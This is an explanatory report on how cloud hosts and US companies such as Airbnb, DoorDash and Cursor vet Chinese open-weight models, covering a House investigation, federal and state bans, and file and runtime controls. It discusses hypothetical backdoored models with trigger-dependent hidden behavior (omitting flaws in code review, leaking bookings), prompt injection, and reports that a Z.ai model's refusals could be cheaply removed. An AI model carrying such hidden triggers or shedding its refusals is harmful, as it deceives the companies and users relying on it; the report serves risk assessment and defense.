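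These tools can find problems that a customer knows to look for. One example guardrail from AWS blocks prompts containing the word "politics." A bank worried about embarrassing answers might find that useful, but a word filter would not detect a missing safety check in working code. The scoring tool is similarly limited by the questions in the test data.

### Google Cloud

Google offers the widest documented mix of the three Chinese model families. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists hosted versions from R1-0528 to V4.1-Flash, including V3.1 and V3.2. Google's *Now GA* announced two Qwen3 models, one of them for coding, as services that Google runs itself. Kimi K2 Thinking appears in Google Cloud's list of hosted open models that can reuse earlier parts of a conversation to save money.

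In Google's forum thread *NEW Model API on Vertex AI*, a customer repeatedly asked for DeepSeek-V3.2. The first reply was that Google did not yet plan to host the model because it was experimental, and a later one was that the company was "monitoring the demand." Google did eventually host it. The exchange suggests that Google considers demand when choosing models, so a model's presence in the catalog doesn't by itself mean that Google has judged it secure.

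When Google Cloud announced that it was offering DeepSeek's R1, it told customers that the service running the model "does not have any outbound internet access." This assurance is unusually concrete because it describes a physical or software barrier, not just a policy. The model could not contact DeepSeek directly even if DeepSeek had trained it to try. The barrier doesn't affect the answers sent back to customers, whose own software may then act on them.

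Google's other assurances are broader. Google Cloud writes that all its ways of running open models include its "security best practices by default." In another post, it describes the more than 200 models in its catalog, including Qwen and DeepSeek, as "validated." The surrounding passage is about the days developers can lose to setting up software and choosing hardware, so "validated" probably means the models run properly. Google advises customers to make R1-0528 safe enough for a finished product by adding Model Armor, its separate filter for prompts and answers.

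Cloud platforms can also retire the models they host. Google Cloud scheduled DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text from images, for retirement on October 21, 2026, and suggested that customers who still wanted it run it themselves from Google's catalog. Those customers would take over some of the work of running it securely.

### What the assurances cover

Sorting the statements by subject shows how uneven they are.

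| Subject | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where data go | Direct models run on Azure with no connection to the developer | Inputs and outputs do not go to the developer | Hosted R1 has no outbound internet access |
| Safety of files and serving software | Four scans for its most prominent models | General security features of Bedrock | General "security best practices" |
| Safety tests | Tests of R1 and R1-0528; weak results for several DeepSeek models, without figures | Tools for customers to run | A filter for customers to add |
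| Search for hidden behavior | A research scanner, with no reported use on hosted Chinese models | No statement found | No statement found |

Customers can check the promises about data fairly well. The promises are specific, auditors know how to examine them, and a host that broke one would risk losing customers who don't use Chinese AI. Microsoft also describes its file scans in reasonably specific terms, but has published little about what the scans found.

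Outsiders have the least information to check about safety tests. Of the three companies, only Microsoft seems to have published its own findings about the Chinese models it hosts. It gives neither the test questions nor the scores, so another laboratory could not repeat the work or tell whether a new DeepSeek model had improved. Microsoft did publish a paper about the research scanner's method, but it recommends treating the scanner as one component of a broader defense.

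### Who is responsible for the model's behavior

All three companies tell customers to evaluate the models themselves. On its card for Kimi K2.6, Microsoft advises customers to test thoroughly before launch and keep monitoring afterward, and requires them to follow its code of conduct for AI services. Amazon and Google give similar advice about filters. These product-page instructions do not settle who would pay if a model caused damage, but they show that the hosts expect customers to catch problems.

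Microsoft takes on some responsibility for models it sells directly. It bills for them through Azure, supports them and covers them under its service-level agreements. Such agreements usually set a minimum share of the time that a service must be available, so a model could meet that requirement and still occasionally write insecure code.

Microsoft acknowledges in its post on securing models that "no scans can detect all malicious action" and compares the problem to that of any other third-party software. It advises customers to rely partly on intermediaries such as Microsoft, but above all on "an organization's own trust (or lack thereof) for its provider," which for R1 is DeepSeek. Many companies rent R1 from Microsoft so that they don't have to trust DeepSeek. Using Microsoft's servers can spare them from trusting DeepSeek with their data, but by Microsoft's own account they still have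 to decide whether to trust DeepSeek as the model's maker.

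## What Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor and other adopters run and how they vet it

Cloud hosts expect customers to test the models they rent, but few customers have publicly described how they do it. Some of the most detailed accounts come from an investigation by two US House committees into Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. The security controls DoorDash listed for the committees protect its model files and limit the damage a model could do, but none of them checks for hidden behavior.

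### The House investigation

The Republican chairmen of the two committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, opened the investigation on April 29, 2026, with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. They wrote to DoorDash on July 31 and published a 50-page report on November 20. All three companies were already known to use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen publicly, an outside developer had found Kimi inside Anysphere's Cursor, and a DoorDash co-founder had posted on X about using Kimi. A company that used such models quietly would probably not have received a letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive."

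The companies answered with documents, written responses and briefings. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say in the report's foreword that they also reviewed internal evaluation records. Most of the figures about the three companies therefore come from the companies themselves. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the report and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law.

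Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that all three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Security is not among these criteria, although a company could still reject a model on security grounds after choosing it for other reasons.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) rightly asked Airbnb whether it had evaluated the weights independently before using them. They also asked whether anyone had audited the weights for "backdoors, poisoned parameters, hidden data exfiltration mechanisms, or deliberately degraded safety guardrails." If nobody had, they asked to see any internal discussion of that decision.

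Three months later, the committees asked DoorDash more precise questions in a July letter. They requested the source of every Chinese model the company had tried, any hash used to verify its files, and the results of any tests for "anomalous or trigger dependent behavior." For each kind of test DoorDash had not run, they asked whether it thought the test irrelevant, had relied on someone else's, had accepted the risk or had dealt with it another way.

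By then the chairmen had also softened their tone. In April, they told Airbnb that American companies using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state." The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) says they then had "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere. In July, they told DoorDash that companies might reduce some risks to their data by running open weights on servers they choose. They also wrote that even if Moonshot had trained its models on the answers of American ones without permission, as it is accused of doing, this would not by itself show that a model had "compromised weights."

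### Airbnb's customer support

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reported that he preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for the company's customer service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap."

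Airbnb has since told the committees that it runs customized versions of Qwen on the servers of US-based service providers. One version powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb trained further for this task, summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb said that closed models offered only "limited flexibility" for such customization.

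The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. In April, they had warned Airbnb about companies that send prompts to a remote API under Chinese jurisdiction, but Airbnb describes a different setup for its Qwen models. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and has paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

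The location of the servers does not affect what Qwen writes. A support model with hidden behavior might leave a guest's complaint about a broken smoke alarm out of a summary, or reveal details of someone else's booking when a message contained a certain phrase. The assistant answers messages from the public, so anyone who knew the phrase could type it. Testing would be unlikely to find the phrase by chance. A test of 1,000 sample conversations would cover only about as many as Airbnb's assistant handles in 18 minutes. Nobody has shown that Qwen does anything like this.

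It is unclear what Airbnb told the committees about its checks. Reporters who covered the investigation describe where Airbnb runs Qwen but not whether it tested the weights, though Airbnb may well have said more in its documents and briefing. Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

The committees' evidence against Qwen was indirect. In their letter to Airbnb, they cited tests of DeepSeek by CAISI, CrowdStrike and the networking company Cisco, and argued that Qwen "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities" into Airbnb's systems because Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese content rules as DeepSeek. The shared rules are a good reason to test Qwen for the bias CrowdStrike found in R1, but they don't show that Qwen has it. And CrowdStrike measured flaws in code, whereas Airbnb said it used Qwen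 for conversations and summaries.

### DoorDash's code reviewer and its 25 model families

The food delivery company DoorDash uses a Chinese model in its AI code reviewer, which checks proposed software changes for mistakes. On July 6, 2026, co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X that the system sent easier work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. Fang said this approach had let DoorDash introduce open-weight models without lowering the quality of its code.

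DoorDash based its decision at least partly on DashBench, its internal coding benchmark. Kimi and Fable together performed better and cost less than the company's existing system, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, described this as though each model had beaten the older ones. But the published result was for the two working together, so Fable may have made up for weaknesses in Kimi.

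A benchmark like this is useful for choosing a code reviewer but, as in the Northfield example, could easily miss hidden behavior. If a developer had trained the reviewer to overlook a certain kind of flaw in files that mentioned a particular payment system, the reviewer would not comment on the flaw, and the missing comment would look normal because reviewers often have none. The committees seem to have recognized this limitation, because they asked DoorDash for any security evaluation it had done separately from its tests of coding performance and cost.

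Code review is only a small part of DoorDash's use of Chinese models. The company told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had authorized 25 Chinese model families and put each to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. At the average price for open models in the Menlo survey, $5,000 would pay for about 38 billion tokens. DoorDash's costs may differ, but even the least-used of the 25 probably processed a lot of text.

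Vetting that many models is a large and continuing job. A family usually includes several sizes and versions, each with its own weights. The company would have to repeat any behavioral test for each new version, because a clean result for one does not show that the next would pass.

DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The six-month figure supports the committees' concern about dependence, though the rest of the answer suggests that the problem is limited. The delay also matters for security, because if someone discovered hidden behavior in the embedded model, DoorDash might have to keep using it for months with extra precautions or turn off part of the larger system.

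### The controls DoorDash listed

DoorDash told the committees, in a passage that Uren quotes, that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. It also said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and "proposed actions" as untrusted and relies on "overlapping guardrails."

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the hash of DoorDash's copy of Kimi matches that of Moonshot's original, nobody has altered the file in transit. Secure file formats rule out the malicious code that some older formats can carry.

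The other measures apply while the model is running. Treating outputs as untrusted means that a person or another program checks them before anything depends on them, much as a website checks what visitors type into a form. The same goes for actions the model proposes, such as running a command. Guardrails are filters and rules outside the model, and they overlap so that one may catch what another misses.

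DoorDash's list covers some of the committees' questions better than others.

| What the committees asked DoorDash about | Controls on DoorDash's list that apply |
|---|---|
| Integrity of model files and unauthorized changes | Hashes, secure file formats |
| Insecure code | Outputs treated as untrusted |
| Leaks of data | Outputs and proposed actions treated as untrusted, guardrails |
| Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it | Inputs treated as untrusted, guardrails |
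| Misuse of tools or permissions | Proposed actions treated as untrusted |
| Behavior that depends on a trigger | None that looks for it, though the others might limit the harm |

DoorDash seems to have concentrated on limiting what a bad model could do, which is sensible because the company has no reliable way to read weights. For instance, a rule could block a model's attempt to send customer records to an unknown address, whether the cause was a backdoor, a hijacking or an ordinary mistake. The approach is weaker when the harm comes from something the model fails to do. If a model reviewing code overlooked a flaw, there would be no action for a rule to block, and DoorDash would have to rely on a person or another model to find the flaw.

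Outsiders know about these controls only from DoorDash's description. The company did not say in that passage how often the guardrails had stopped anything, or whether the same controls apply to all 25 model families. It may have described behavioral tests elsewhere in its answers. When the committees first wrote, a spokesperson told reporters only that DoorDash looked forward to discussing how it uses AI "safely and responsibly."

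Uren found the list reassuring. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was much more critical of companies in general. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that businesses looking for lower costs "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues." DoorDash's answer is some evidence against this, but it comes from one large company with experienced engineers that knew Congress would read it. It's much harder to say how smaller companies handle these risks when nobody asks them.

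### The undisclosed base of Composer 2

Cursor's customers could not have vetted the Chinese model because they didn't know it was there. Anysphere released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" at roughly a tenth of the running cost of leading American models. It said it had built Composer 2 by further training "a base model", which it did not name. Within hours of the release, according to the committees' letter to Anysphere, an independent developer looking at the data Cursor exchanged with its servers noticed an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5.

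Anysphere then confirmed the model's origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base." The company's technical report on Composer 2 now names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point, according to Constantin.

The developer identified the base model from a name Anysphere had left in its network traffic. Customers were lucky, since a vendor that wanted to hide a model's origin could change the name. Moonshot's hashes would not have helped, because further training changes the weights, so the hash of Composer 2's file would not match that of Kimi K2.5. Customers also couldn't have computed Composer 2's hash, because they use the model through Cursor and never receive the file.

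The omission matters more for Cursor than for many other products because many businesses use it and it can read their code. The committees cited press figures of more than one million daily users and 50,000 business customers, including more than half of the Fortune 500. Cursor may read a programmer's current file, the surrounding project and the conversation so far. At some companies, that includes the code that controls logins or encryption. A company with a rule against Chinese models could have broken that rule by updating Cursor.

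The committees asked Anysphere for records of any security audit, red-teaming or "backdoor detection effort" on a Chinese model in its products, or for its reasons if it had done none. They also asked how it independently checked base models for poisoned weights before using them. News accounts of the final report don't include Anysphere's answers, and Cursor did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

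Anysphere has publicly described two other safeguards, both of which the committees mentioned in their letter. One is SOC 2 Type II certification for relevant Cursor systems, which requires an outside auditor to examine a company's security controls over a period of time. The certification is useful evidence about how Anysphere handles customers' code, but it doesn't test the model, so Composer 2 could write insecure code without putting the certification at risk.

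The second safeguard is a partnership that Cursor announced on April 21 with Chainguard, an open-source security company. Programmers build much of their software from components that others have published, and an AI model may recommend one that is malicious or out of date. Chainguard's role is to steer Cursor's models toward vetted components. This would help if a model had a hidden tendency to recommend compromised components, but not if it left a safety check out of code it wrote.

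Anysphere has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk," not because it found a flaw in Kimi.

### What the committees documented about hidden vulnerabilities

When the investigation began, Moolenaar told Jones that Chinese models introduce hidden vulnerabilities. He and Garbarino were more cautious in their final report, where their fifth finding is that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." This is a reasonable point about the limits of testing, and it can be true even if none of the models contains a hidden vulnerability.

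Bot Mutiny describes the main evidence for the finding. One item appears to be CrowdStrike's research on politically sensitive prompts, which the committees had cited in April. This evidence is the most relevant to adopters because the flaw would end up in their own software. However, CrowdStrike doubted that the flaw was deliberate.

The rest of the evidence is mostly about what criminals and spies could do with the models. An American AI developer and government testers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, assessed the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and concluded that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model normally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but for an estimated $4,400 someone could reduce that to between 3 and 6 percent. In the foreword, the chairmen also describe attacks on several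 South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

These dangers are serious, but they have little to do with whether Airbnb should use Qwen. A bank that bans every Chinese model from its offices is just as exposed to a hacker who uses one. Removing a model's refusals shows that someone with the weights can easily change its behavior, but not that its developer hid something in it.

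The committees do not appear to have tested any models themselves. According to Smalley, they drew their findings from hearings, from classified briefings and advisories from government agencies, and from the companies. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies obtain them. The committees had access to more evidence than they published, and the report has a classified annex. Bot Mutiny's summary may also leave out some of the public evidence, since the full discussion of the fifth finding begins on page 29.

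Uren called the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy." He argued that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, and that companies should plan for them wherever a model comes from. He is right about the technical difficulty, because the usual tests would be just as likely to miss a trigger that OpenAI or Meta had trained into a model.

The chairmen's best reply is that, as they told Airbnb, China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work," and Alibaba could not in practice refuse. If they are right, a Chinese developer is more likely than an American one to plant hidden behavior on a government's orders, though neither is known to have done so. A company can't determine how much more likely by checking hashes, because that depends on Chinese politics. DoorDash's controls would be worthwhile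 either way, but someone who shared the chairmen's estimate of the risk would want stronger evidence before using Kimi in code review.

### Other companies that have endorsed Chinese models

Several other American executives have publicly recommended Chinese models, though they have said more about price and performance than about security. According to a CNBC passage quoted on Slashdot, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy have both promoted Chinese models to cut costs. The passage doesn't describe what Coinbase uses the models for or how it checks them, although hidden flaws in code would matter to a cryptocurrency company.

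Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and former Facebook executive, said in 2025 that he had moved his company's work from Amazon's Bedrock to Kimi K2 because it was "way more performant," according to The Wire China. Bedrock is a service that hosts models, so he may have changed hosts as well as models. A customer who changes hosts also has to check the new host's promises about data.

Thinking Machines Lab, the startup led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, made Chinese models easier for other companies to adopt in 2025 by releasing a tool for customizing open models, including eight versions of Qwen. If a business used the tool to build a product on Qwen, its customers would have to rely on the business to tell them, as Cursor's customers did in March 2026.

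## Company and government bans on Chinese models

Most of the corporate bans that security firms reported in early 2025 blocked DeepSeek's app and website. These blocks stop employees from sending data to DeepSeek, but a company that has one can still run R1 on an American server. A US federal order that became public in October 2026 is much broader because it also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but it does not apply to Kimi or Qwen.

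### Corporate blocks in early 2025

On January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Bloomberg reported that "hundreds" of companies were restricting access to DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Tax's *DeepSeek's AI Restricted by 'Hundreds' of Companies in Days* (2025), the number came from Nadir Izrael, chief technology officer of the security firm Armis, who was describing his own customers. A version of the story in Claims Journal (2025) reports that about 70 percent of Armis customers had asked for blocks, and that 52 percent of clients at Netskope, which sells software for controlling which websites employees can visit, were blocking DeepSeek's site entirely.

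Customers of security firms are probably more cautious than most businesses, so these figures are weak evidence about companies in general. Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek Unveiled* reports a lower figure, a "26% block rate" for DeepSeek's chatbot from January 1 to February 10, 2025. That may be the share of attempts to use the chatbot that were blocked, rather than the share of customers that blocked it, and more than a third of the period came before R1's release.

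Some of the blocks may have had little to do with China. Palo Alto Networks' product automatically classifies new AI apps as unsanctioned, so cautious customers can block them by default. The US Department of Agriculture blocked DeepSeek and other public AI sites based on risk ratings in a Microsoft security product, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*.

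The bans seem to have outlasted the initial alarm, at least in Australia. Information Age reported that almost 70 percent of Netskope's surveyed Australian customers had banned DeepSeek outright, based on data up to July 2025.

Reports name few of the companies that have blocked DeepSeek. Kowatek's *‘Hundreds’ of companies are blocking DeepSeek over China data risks* names one, the law firm Fox Rothschild. Mehdi Osman, chief executive of the software startup OpenReplay, told Bloomberg that he had decided against using DeepSeek's API over security concerns. Neither account mentions a rule against running DeepSeek's weights on other servers. Banks, law firms and defense contractors may have such rules without announcing them.

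Izrael said his customers worried most about data leaking to the Chinese government: "You don't know where your information goes." DeepSeek stated in its privacy terms that it stored data in China and might share it with public authorities. Researchers at the security company Wiz had also found a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone on the internet and contained some users' chat history. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. These are good reasons to keep employees off DeepSeek's service, but they don't apply to a copy of R1 running on a company's own servers.

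### Microsoft's ban on the DeepSeek app

Microsoft began offering R1 on Azure on January 29, 2025, the day before Bloomberg's report. In May, its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that Microsoft did not let its own employees use the DeepSeek app. The two positions are consistent if the concern is data going to China. An engineer who pastes a confidential contract into the app sends it to DeepSeek, but the contract stays with Microsoft if the engineer uses R1 on Azure. The Department of Agriculture followed the same logic when it used Microsoft's software to block DeepSeek on its network from January 28.

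Smith's other concern was Chinese propaganda. The model can produce it on any server, so moving the model to Azure would not help unless Microsoft also retrained it or filtered its answers.

### Avoiding the weights because of geopolitical risk

A company may also avoid Chinese weights because it expects customers or governments to object. In Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025), Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, said he was considering Alibaba's Qwen but that some clients might be uncomfortable with Chinese-made AI. He also worried that Washington might sanction Alibaba or effectively blacklist its models. "We don't want to get caught in that trap," he said. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, replied that data security was not a significant issue, because companies can build on the models "without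 any connection to China." Triolo is right that the data need not go to China, but Barton's clients might still object, and sanctions could make even a safe model unusable.

Cursor's developer, Anysphere, gave a similar reason in 2026 when it told two House committees that it would look into dropping Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk," according to the committees' report, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. This is a plan to explore a phase-out, not a ban, and the quoted sentence gives no date.

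Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had specific reasons to worry about Moonshot. In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly training on American models' answers on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of companies that face export restrictions, would be "on the table." Beijing was also reportedly considering its own export controls, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Either government could therefore disrupt a product that depended on future versions of Kimi.

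Anysphere also had a possible replacement in SpaceX's Grok models. SpaceX bought the company in August, and Mint reports that Cursor has been involved in training Grok.

The planned phase-out of Kimi is not evidence that the model is unsafe. If Anysphere had found a flaw, it might have repaired the model or switched to Qwen. Neither step would remove the geopolitical risk, which would remain even if someone could prove that Kimi had no hidden behavior.

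### The federal order against DeepSeek

The broadest American ban in force applies to federal civilian agencies. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, signed it on July 24, 2026, and it took effect that day, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not publish it until October. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* explains that Mullin acted under a 2018 law on supply chain security in government purchasing.

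The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) applies that wording only to removal, but The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that agencies may not buy such products either. The difference probably matters little, since an agency would gain nothing by buying software it had to remove at once.

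The phrase "DeepSeek implementations" is more open to dispute. It almost certainly covers R1 on Azure, because DeepSeek developed the model, and probably covers a product that an American vendor made by further training R1. It is less clear whether it covers a version of Meta's Llama that a company trained on R1's answers, and DHS would have to decide. That model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but it might pick up some of R1's behavior, as CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's own distilled version of Llama.

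Most of DHS's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. DHS warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts, may track users and could pass what they type to the Chinese government. These reasons would justify a ban on the app and the API, but DHS needed a reason that applied to the model itself to justify also removing the weights from American servers.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." The evidence it then gave, quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, was research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app is ordinary software that sends text to the model, so a flaw in it might expose a user's messages but is not evidence of what DeepSeek trained into the weights. DHS also warned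 that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is a concern whichever server runs them. The department may have stronger evidence that it has not published.

The temporary precautions are also better suited to DeepSeek's app than to its downloadable weights. Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep more detailed logs and watch for data leaving their systems. These measures might catch an employee using the app, but they would not detect that a model running on an agency's own server had left a safety check out of some code.

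Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical function. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) gives the deadline as 60 days from the date of issue. Counting from the day Mullin signed the order, the deadline was September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a vendor that first heard of it in October may have been too late to ask an agency to seek an exception. DHS will review the order every year.

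### What the order requires of contractors

The order also binds many private companies that sell to the government. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, says the order could require immediate action from civilian contractors whose contracts contain one of two standard purchasing clauses. They must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them while performing the contract. A contractor that finds any such products has three business days to report them.

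The rule on use during a contract covers more than a rule on delivered products would. For example, a software company would violate the order if it used DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers to write part of a benefits website for a civilian agency, even if the agency never received the model. The company could apparently still use R1 for an unrelated commercial customer.

The civilian order does not cover military and intelligence purchases, which have their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the orders define the banned products differently, and that the civilian restrictions are broader because they include products developed using DeepSeek implementations. A Department of Agriculture contractor may therefore face a stricter rule on this point than a Pentagon contractor. The military and intelligence orders give no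 detailed reasons for excluding DeepSeek.

### Proposals to extend the ban to other Chinese models

In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the two House committees recommended building on the DeepSeek order by prohibiting all Chinese-developed AI models in federal information systems and in work on federal contracts, according to Mint. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban would have a narrow waiver process. The chairmen also recommended keeping the models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and prohibiting the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, Yeni Şafak reports. Congress had not enacted any of these recommendations when the report came out.

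These proposals would not affect many commercial uses. Airbnb could presumably keep using Qwen for guests' complaints, and a power company might be able to use it for billing questions but not to help run the grid. The effect on derivative models is less clear, because lawmakers would need to specify whether a model like Composer 2 still counts as developed in China after Anysphere's further training. If it did not, a contractor could avoid the ban by using a retrained model, which might still contain hidden behavior from the original.

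In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would create a public list of AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries and bar federal agencies from adopting them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill included exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, and that companies could get off the list by showing they were free of an adversary's influence. A company could prove a change of ownership with documents, but it would find it much harder to prove that it had not trained something into an older model.

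In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a far wider ban. Its draft contract clause prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities," which would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones. GSA dropped the prohibition in June after industry objected to the draft's breadth, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause applies when an agency buys a system that has a language model as a material feature and government data go into or come out of the model. It exempts most of a contractor's internal use.

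Uren argues that the United States should not ban foreign open-weight models outright, because they fill a gap that American developers have left. He cites Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI models in July 2026. The company needed to analyze real attack commands, but the safety filters on leading American models blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Z.ai was already on the Entity List at the time of the House report, so American companies can evidently keep using a listed developer's published weights.

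The Trump administration is reportedly considering a measure milder than a ban, which would require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. According to Asianet Newsable, the proposal has been described as a "name and shame" campaign. It could discourage companies like Airbnb, whose customers might object, from using the models.

### Rules in US states and allied countries

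State bans mostly bind public employees. Virginia's order, described in Hampton Roads Messenger's *DeepSeek AI Ban on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, forbids state workers to download or use the DeepSeek app on government devices or networks. It does not mention the model's weights. Louisiana went further by banning AI tools "developed or operated" by hostile foreign governments from state agencies, public schools and universities, according to Business Report's *Gov. Landry bans state use of AI software tied to ‘hostile’ nations*. The Louisiana order names DeepSeek specifically, since DeepSeek is a private company and the general wording, read literally, might not cover it.

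In Europe, the early action came from privacy regulators. Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek blocked "with immediate effect" in January 2025 to protect Italians' data, and Ireland's regulator asked the company how it handled users' information. An Italian business that ran DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers would not send DeepSeek any data, so the Italian regulator's stated reason would not apply to it. Taiwan told government departments in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Hoover Institution.

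The American bans and the chairmen's proposal differ most in how they treat the weights and derivative models.

| Ban or proposal | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's weights on other servers | Products derived from DeepSeek | Kimi and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate network blocks, 2025 | Blocked | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Microsoft's rule for employees | Forbidden | Microsoft sells access | Microsoft released its own | Microsoft sells access to Kimi |
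| Virginia's order | Forbidden to state workers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Federal civilian order, 2026 | Forbidden | Almost certainly forbidden | Forbidden, with unclear limits | Not covered |
| House chairmen's proposal | Forbidden in federal work | Forbidden in federal work | Unclear | Forbidden in federal work |

### Whether a company can honor a ban

A ban on the DeepSeek app is fairly easy to enforce because the app has to contact DeepSeek. A company can block the addresses the app uses and check its network logs for attempts to reach them. But the US Transportation Department had trouble at first blocking all of DeepSeek's addresses, an official told FedScoop.

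A ban on the weights is much harder to enforce. If a vendor runs a Kimi-based product on American servers, its customers' computers connect only to the vendor, and the logs contain nothing about Moonshot. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only because an outside developer noticed a label. The DeepSeek order would not have applied to Composer 2, but a contractor could just as easily buy a product with an undisclosed DeepSeek base.

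Such a contractor might make a reasonable inquiry, receive a false or incomplete answer and keep using the product. The three-day deadline would not help, because it starts only when the contractor identifies a DeepSeek product. GSA's new clause for language models creates a similar problem. According to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors may have to meet its requirements even when they don't control the underlying model, yet may depend on the model's provider for the information they must disclose.

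Companies that download models themselves can comply with a ban most easily, since they choose the files and can keep a record of them. Others can require vendors to name the base model in the contract and give notice before changing it. A customer could then seek damages or cancel if a vendor lied, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A vendor may also not know what the base model is, if it licensed the model from another company that had already renamed it.

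## File checks, isolated hosting and limits on what a model can do

A company that uses a Chinese model can protect itself without testing how the model behaves. It can verify the model's files, run them on servers that cannot reach the developer, and restrict what the model does while it is working. DoorDash told Congress that it uses several such measures. Most of these measures could not reveal hidden behavior. A few could, but they would only turn up a bad result, such as a flaw in some code, without showing that a trigger had caused it.

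### Hashes

To check a model's hash, an adopter runs a standard program over the downloaded file and gets a short string of characters. If the string matches the one the developer published, the file is almost certainly identical to the developer's. A common type of hash, SHA-256, has about 10^77 possible values, so changing even one of Kimi K2's trillion weights would in practice always produce a different string. Large models usually come as many files, and the adopter has to check each one.

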